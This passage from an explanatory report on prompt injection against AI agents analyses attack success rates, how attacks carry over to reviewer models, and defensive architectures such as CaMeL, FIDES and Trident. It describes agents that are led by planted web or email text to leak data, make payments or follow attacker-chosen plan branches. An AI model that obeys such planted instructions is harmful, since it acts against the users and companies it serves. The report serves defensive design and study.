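Most of the models also ran without their "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. When the researchers reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking on and 35% with it off, but one model isn't enough to show that thinking generally helps.

### When the reviewer reads the same text

A company can have another model review each tool call before the software runs it. The reviewer receives the user's request, the company's rules and the call's arguments, and can approve the call, reject it or refer it to a person. To save money, a system can run simpler checks first. MCP-Guard, for example, uses a static scanner, then a trained detector, and then a language model.

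If the reviewer also reads the page that deceived the agent, the same page may deceive the reviewer. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(agent fails) × P(reviewer fails, given that the agent failed)

If the agent and the reviewer would each fail against 2% of attacks on its own, and their failures were independent, 0.04% of attacks would get past both. But if the reviewer missed half of the attacks that had deceived the agent, the rate would be 1%.

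Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A text that deceives a strong agent may therefore deceive a weaker reviewer, even one from another company.

These tests measured whether a model would take a harmful action, not whether it would approve one. A reviewer has a narrower job and can refuse without having to complete the user's task, so it may do better than the rerun rates suggest. However, an attacker who knows about the reviewer could write text aimed at both models.

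One solution is to show the reviewer only the user's request and the proposed call, not the fetched text. The attacker can then influence the reviewer only through the call's arguments. These leave little room for persuasive text if they consist of an account number and an amount, but more if they include the body of an email.

A reviewer with such a limited view may not recognise the harm. In one competition scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wanted it to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read. An assistant might reasonably mark messages as read while sorting email, so the call would look normal to a reviewer that couldn't read this one.

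The organisers avoided this problem when they scored the agents' answers by removing the attacker's text from the conversation they gave the judging model. They could do this because they knew exactly where that text was. A company's reviewer doesn't know which part of a web page an attacker wrote, or whether an attacker wrote any of it.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a reviewer that reads everything as an independent safeguard, but it applies less to a reviewer with a restricted view. A restricted reviewer could still stop a hotel-booking agent from emailing an itinerary to a stranger, though it would probably miss a booking at the wrong hotel.

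### Results from newer models

OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 system card with prompt-injection results on 3 August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against the Sol version. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, generated these attacks and sent them through the chat. Attacks placed in material that an agent processed succeeded much more often, averaging 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

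The rate can differ greatly between tests. In MemoryDojo, which used other attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed planted text about 23% of the time when it was retrieved by either of two of the memory systems. A low rate for material fetched directly from a tool may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will treat the same material when it comes back through memory.

OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. In discussing the model's alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies equally to tests of prompt injection.

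Anthropic has also reported improvements. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the company's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections in coding tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic said had achieved the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. In September Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the external Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark.

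*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, is less favourable, concluding that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections. Both assessments could be right if they refer to different tests, since a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

Gray Swan also gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, so that they could improve their defences. Training on those attacks is a good use of the data, but it makes later scores on Gray Swan's benchmark harder to interpret, because a developer that does so may do better on the benchmark than it would against new attacks.

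In the competition's reruns, the saved attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on the newer Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. Since some of the attacks were saved for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, the comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro. But the researchers kept at most nine attacks for each model and scenario, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 were saved for that reason. Even if all of those had worked again, the rest would have succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro about 36% of the time, still more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

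These rates are much higher than the competition's headline rates because the collection contained only attacks that had already succeeded against some model. They don't mean that 16% of all attacks on Gemini 3 Pro would work.

Developers are difficult to rank by their published figures because a lower percentage could reflect an easier test. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama. Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and an internal set of 129 browser environments, while OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

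All these figures are also for models that now have successors. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than the OpenAI and Google models in these tests. A company choosing a model should look for a test of that version with the tools and filters it plans to use.

### Why a small rate still matters

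An attacker can often try many times, at little cost. If each attempt has the same chance of success p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. At Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 39%.

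| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 95.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 1% over 1,000 attempts, a defence would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 100,000.

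The formula counts only attack attempts that reach the model, and an agent that reads thousands of pages a day may go months without encountering one. But one attacker could send the same email to 100 employees, and the company could suffer a breach if any of their assistants obeyed it.

The formula also requires a success rate per attempt, but some tests report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If a test allows 200 attempts per scenario, that share already includes the effect of repetition and can be far higher than the rate per attempt.

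Attempts are only approximately independent, partly because some planted texts work much better than others. Suppose 1% of texts work half the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who tries 100 different texts has about a 39% chance of at least one success, but sending one randomly chosen text 100 times gives only about a 1% chance, because 99% of texts never work.

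Real attacks vary in how reliably they succeed, though they don't fall into such neat groups. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models, far more often than attacks in general work against those models.

Some scenarios are also harder to attack than others. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of roughly 324 each. If participants had divided their attempts evenly and every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have failed to beat only about seven scenarios, but they failed to beat 24. They didn't divide their attempts evenly, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that Opus's weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks. For a particular target, the chance of success over 100 attempts could therefore be close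 to zero or well above 39%.

Attackers can learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition, total successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants didn't appear to be running out of ideas. Successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and SecAlign-70B, grew faster at times, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and reused it.

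Outside a competition, the attacker usually gets less feedback, and the defender can respond. A company that notices the first few malicious emails can block the sender or warn its employees, so the attacker may never get 100 attempts.

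## System designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Persistent attackers will eventually deceive some agents, however well developers train their models. But a company can still decide beforehand what a deceived agent can read, change or send.

### Planning for a model that gets confused

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and so advises designers to plan for successful attacks.

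Designers should assume that an attacker has direct access to any tool the model can call. They should therefore rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are rules that ordinary software enforces the same way every time. They should also log tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may expose them. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

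David C links these steps to a baseline AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. NIST says they could, for example, use several models with different permissions.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, because many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

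David C also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's:

allowed(agent) = allowed(user) ∩ allowed(source)

Here ∩ means that only the permissions both have are kept. The blogger may not spend the company's money, so the travel agent couldn't either once it had read the blog. Taken literally, the rule would stop it from booking any hotel it had found on the web. More elaborate designs are meant to keep this protection while still letting the agent make the booking.

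### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start again with an empty context window, a person should supervise the agent or the company should use another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last property covers payments and deletions as well as data theft.

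The travel agent has all three properties, since it reads the web, holds the company's login and makes payments. The company could split the task so that one session searches the web without the login, the employee picks a hotel from the results, and a fresh session books it without reading any web pages.

The rule needs no new software, but its effectiveness depends largely on what a company counts as sensitive. If a company doesn't count its booking account, it might let the agent read the web and book hotels unsupervised, and a blog could still steer the agent to the wrong hotel.

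### Scoped credentials and sandboxes

A scoped credential works only for certain actions or resources, and a short-lived one soon expires. The travel agent could have a key that allows it to read one employee's calendar for an hour and a payment card with a limit of €750. A thief who copied the key would have at most an hour to use it. Expiry doesn't stop an injection that acts at once, so limits on scope matter more against that kind of attack.

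Permissions can also expire after one use. *Trident* (2026), which presents a design for agents that must adapt to what they read, gives the example of a rule allowing one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier already on file. The account number must come from the company's own records, because an attacker could have written the one in the invoice. The amount comes from the invoice, so the rule caps it.

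Software outside the model has to enforce limits on what an agent can do, since a deceived model might ignore them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such controls by inserting harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. Enforcing permissions outside the model reduced usefulness on the AgentDojo benchmark by 8.6 percentage points, with simulated human approval for some calls.

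A sandbox limits what a tool's code can do. *SPA* (2026) describes one that can start a fresh container for a tool, with no network access, read-only files, an unprivileged user account and a time limit. The tool and the rest of the system exchange only structured messages. A password stealer hidden in a skill would have trouble finding passwords in such a container and couldn't send out any it found.

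Many tools can't work without a network, so a company may instead restrict them to a list of permitted addresses. An agent can still send data out through a permitted address, as it did with the pull request in the GitHub demonstration. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) makes the same point about sandboxes in general. If a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected prompt can still make it email confidential information.

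### One model plans and another reads

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A "quarantined" model reads that text and has no tools. The software stores its answers in named variables, so the privileged model can have the software display an email summary without reading it.

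The design has a flaw, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who has tampered with the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then sends the document, as the user asked, but to the attacker instead of Bob.

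CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, addresses this flaw. Its planning model writes the whole plan as a short program, and an interpreter (ordinary software that runs the program) records where each value came from. These records are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name, Capabilities for Machine Learning. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

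Suppose an employee asks the travel agent to book the cheapest suitable hotel near the Berlin venue for under €250 a night and to email the confirmation. A system like CaMeL could work as follows:

1. The planning model sees the request and the list of tools. It writes a program that searches the web, extracts hotels and prices, books the cheapest one under €250 and emails the employee.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the pages, including the blog post, with a note that they came from the web.
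3. The reading model turns the pages into a list of hotels and prices. If the post tells it to email the itinerary to a stranger, it has no email tool, and the program has no such step.
4. The interpreter picks the cheapest hotel. Because the name and price came from the web, so does the choice.
5. The interpreter checks the booking against the policy. If the policy allows bookings only at hotels in the company's travel system, it refuses any other hotel or asks the employee.
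6. The confirmation goes to the address in the employee's own account, which the policy trusts.

The blogger can't add a step to the program, so the agent never downloads the recommended library. It also misses the discount, even if the offer was genuine.

The blogger can still influence the choice of hotel. If the post gives a false price for a hotel in the company's system, the agent may book it without breaking any rule. A better plan would take the final price from the travel system. A policy that blocked every argument from the web would also keep the false price from affecting the booking, but then the agent couldn't book any hotel it had found on the web.

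The guarantee also depends on the tools being trustworthy and their descriptions accurate. CaMeL wouldn't stop a malicious booking tool from stealing the card details, so it doesn't replace sandboxes or checks on software.

### The tasks CaMeL loses

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The developers of Trident, a rival design, later ran their own tests and found a much larger drop in task completion.

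| Model and design | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, undefended | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, undefended | 86.6% | 86.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with CaMeL | 46.4% | 50.8% | 0% |

With GPT-4.1, CaMeL lost 39 of the 97 tasks. The researchers don't explain why their result is so much worse than the original. It may be partly because they ended a run whenever the policy refused a call, whereas CaMeL can ask the user for approval. They also used different models.

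Under attack, the gap for GPT-4.1 shrinks to about 10 points, because the undefended agent often abandons the user's task when it obeys an injection. For Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL appears to greatly reduce task completion with no benefit, but AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and old, and participants in the Gray Swan competition found attacks that worked on Claude models. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

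Stronger models seem to lose less task completion when CaMeL is added. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They used no data-flow policies, so a full version of CaMeL would probably have lowered task completion further.

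They also found that protecting each agent with CaMeL can still leave a team vulnerable, because one agent may read a poisoned record and pass it on in a message that the next agent treats as its user's request. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra channel lowered task completion on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points.

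Planning ahead is harder for an agent that works from screenshots, because it can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for likely surprises, such as cookie notices. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo, and roughly half of its steps never ran. This design kept up to 57% of the strongest models' performance.

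An attacker can also choose which of a plan's existing branches the agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing such notices. A policy that limits payments or recipients is little help here, because the position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do.

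### Taint tracking and the model's reasoning

CaMeL's records are a form of taint tracking. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses labels without fixing the whole plan in advance. One label says whether data is trusted, and another says who may read it. If z comes from x and y, it gets the stricter combination of their labels:

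label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES can then block a payment or other important action unless trusted text led to it, and block a message unless every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

Software can track a value from one operation to the next in an ordinary program, but a language model computes each word from everything in its context window, and its answer doesn't show which passages influenced it. A paraphrase also loses any tag attached to the original words. The cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading an untrusted passage as untrusted. Under this rule, the travel agent couldn't make a payment for the rest of the session after reading one blog post. This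 build-up of restrictions is known as "label creep".

FIDES avoids much of it by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context. The software stores the text in a variable with its own label and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or send a separate model a question about it. It can also open the variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted.

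In tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its policies. Adding the policies blocked every injection against both, and hiding text in variables let the agent complete more tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Application | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
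|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues' headline gain of 8% comes from comparing the last two columns. Averaged over the four applications, FIDES's task completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of the agent without policies. It did worst on travel, where the policies rarely hindered the ordinary agent but GPT-4o struggled to use variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

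Labels don't cover everything an agent's actions reveal. An agent that accepts a meeting invitation tells the sender that its user is free at that time, even if it never sends the calendar. Costa and colleagues decided not to block such leaks because the rules would have been too restrictive.

### Letting the planner learn a little

Many tasks depend on what an agent reads. If a user asks it to set up any meeting requested in the last three emails, the planner must determine whether those emails contain a request. FIDES can have the separate model check them and restrict its answer to yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong but can't use it to pass an instruction to the planner.

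Trident keeps a running total of such answers. A yes or no counts as 1 bit, and a choice among three suppliers as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An administrator sets a budget β for answers and a second budget σ for signals such as whether a call failed. With everything else held fixed, the attacker can then choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

sequences of visible actions. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

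The bound is weaker in practice than it sounds. A typical run on the paper's benchmark used at least 24 bits in total, which allows nearly 17 million sequences, and even one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it. The budgets were too high to stop anything in the main tests, so the protection came from hiding the text, enforcing the policies and asking the user.

That benchmark has 45 tasks, nearly all of which depend partly on untrusted text. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed only 7.4% of them without an attack. In many failed runs, it refused a harmless call because the call depended on outside data. Trident completed 54.2% under attack with GPT-4.1 and 74.2% with Gemma 4. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, however, Trident cost about 12 cents per task, compared with 3 cents for CaMeL and 1 cent for an undefended agent.

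Another way to lose fewer tasks is to show the planner the rules. In CaMeL and FIDES, the planner can propose calls that the policy will refuse. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, which extends FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that complies. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a document as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

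With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking for any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia and completed slightly more tasks.

An email can contain instructions that people can't see. If a user endorses such an email, the agent may treat those instructions as trusted, so the user would need to see exactly what the model will read before endorsing it.

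### What people approve

All these designs rely on human approval when their rules can't settle a question. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see frequent security prompts may start approving them without much thought.

Evidence from web browsers suggests that whether people heed a warning depends on the warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome users clicked through about a quarter and Firefox users about a tenth. People don't ignore every warning, but these warnings appeared when something unusual happened, whereas an agent may ask for approval as part of every task.

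In the Trident tests, the agent asked for approval about once per task, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of the requests showed the attacker's action. A user would see roughly 10 to 17 harmless requests for each dangerous one, even though every run contained an attack. If only one task in 1,000 contained an attack, a dangerous request would appear about once in 15,000 tasks, and a user could easily approve it by habit.

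Up to 4.8% of attacks on the researchers' own benchmark succeeded when the system granted every request, and none succeeded when it rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. The tests didn't include real users, who would fall somewhere between the two.

How much an approval request shows also matters. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the stolen messages were outside the visible part of the confirmation box. Trident displays every argument of the exact call awaiting approval, marks those that came from untrusted text and lets the user inspect the full contents. Each approval allows that call to run once. The user still has to know whether the hotel or account is the right one.

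Asking for approval less often should help people concentrate. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read harmless data freely, but having them ask for quick confirmation before changing the user's own files and get stronger approval before making payments or sending email. This matches the effort to the possible harm, but an early step that looks harmless can prepare for a later theft.

### Jiang and colleagues' zero-trust architecture

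"Zero trust" is an established approach to network security, which NIST set out in a 2020 guide. Systems that follow it don't trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. Jiang and colleagues apply the idea to everything an agent takes in while it runs. Their architecture has three components, each of which only partly exists.

| Part | What exists | What is still only a proposal |
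|---|---|---|
| Tools bound to a proven identity | Signed packages, pinned versions and registries that check publishers | A registry that also guarantees a tool matches the user's intention |
| Taint tracking through the model's reasoning, with a tamper-proof record | Labels outside the model, as in CaMeL and FIDES | A reliable way to follow a label through the reasoning itself |
| A supervisor model that checks each call before it runs | Prototypes such as MCP-Guard | A supervisor that text written to deceive the agent can't also deceive |

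Binding tools to proven identities would stop an agent that invents a package name from installing whatever package has that name. A cryptographic check can prove that a tool is the one the agent named, but the agent may have named the wrong tool, so Jiang and colleagues go too far when they say that binding would eliminate the problem entirely.

The taint-tracking part is the least developed. If untrusted text influenced the reasoning behind an email or code change, Jiang and colleagues want the system to block it until a person approves it or the software cleans the data. They acknowledge that a model's paraphrasing can remove ordinary tags, and propose a cryptographic ledger as a remedy. A ledger can show that nobody has altered a label since the software recorded it, but not whether the label was right, which is harder to determine.

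They also criticise existing supervisor models for reading the same poisoned text as the agent. Their own supervisor would be isolated, but it would still examine the history of the prompt, and they don't explain how to keep the attacker's words out of that history.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related arrangement with more limited roles. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate approves or rejects them, an executor performs only the approved ones, and an auditor later reviews the log. An audit can reveal an attack that the gate missed, but a payment may already have gone through by then.

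### Security and flexibility

People use agents largely because they can't specify every step themselves, so a design that fixes the steps in advance loses part of an agent's usefulness. Some supporters of such designs openly accept this. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose patterns constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". *Twin Agent* (2026) adds that limited answers often can't give the planner enough information, so developers end up building a special workflow for each task.

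Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller point out that a large company may have hundreds of tools, each with its own rules. This may take less work than it seems. Replacing Trident's handwritten top-level policies with generic ones reduced the share of tasks completed under attack only from 54.2% to 52.5%, and gave users slightly more requests to review.

Kolluri and colleagues question the comparison behind the objection. Researchers usually compare a secure agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that may do anything, but many real agents already ask before every important action. An ordinary agent that had to ask completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without help, compared with 59.1% for Prudentia. Prudentia therefore gives the agent more freedom at a company that would otherwise require approval for everything, though it still feels like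 a restriction to someone who has switched approvals off.

A system can also regain flexibility by asking the user for approval. With Sonnet 4.5, a version of FIDES that could do this completed 75.2% of attacked runs on the Trident benchmark, compared with 64.4% for Trident itself. But the planner in that version usually read text derived from untrusted data, after which the user's judgement was the only check.

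The objection is strongest for open-ended work and much weaker for routine jobs. Booking a hotel follows nearly the same steps every time, so a fixed plan has few drawbacks once somebody has written good tools for it. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar subject can't say in advance what the agent will need to read or do, but that agent may not need a payment card. A company can use a strict design where an agent handles money or secrets and a looser one where a deceived agent could do little harm.

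For some requests, no design can both let the agent do the task and reliably block attacks. If a user says "do what this email says", an attacker's instruction in the email looks just like the legitimate ones. On such tasks, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the system granted every approval. The user can reduce the risk by making the request more specific, for instance by naming the supplier and the most the agent may pay.
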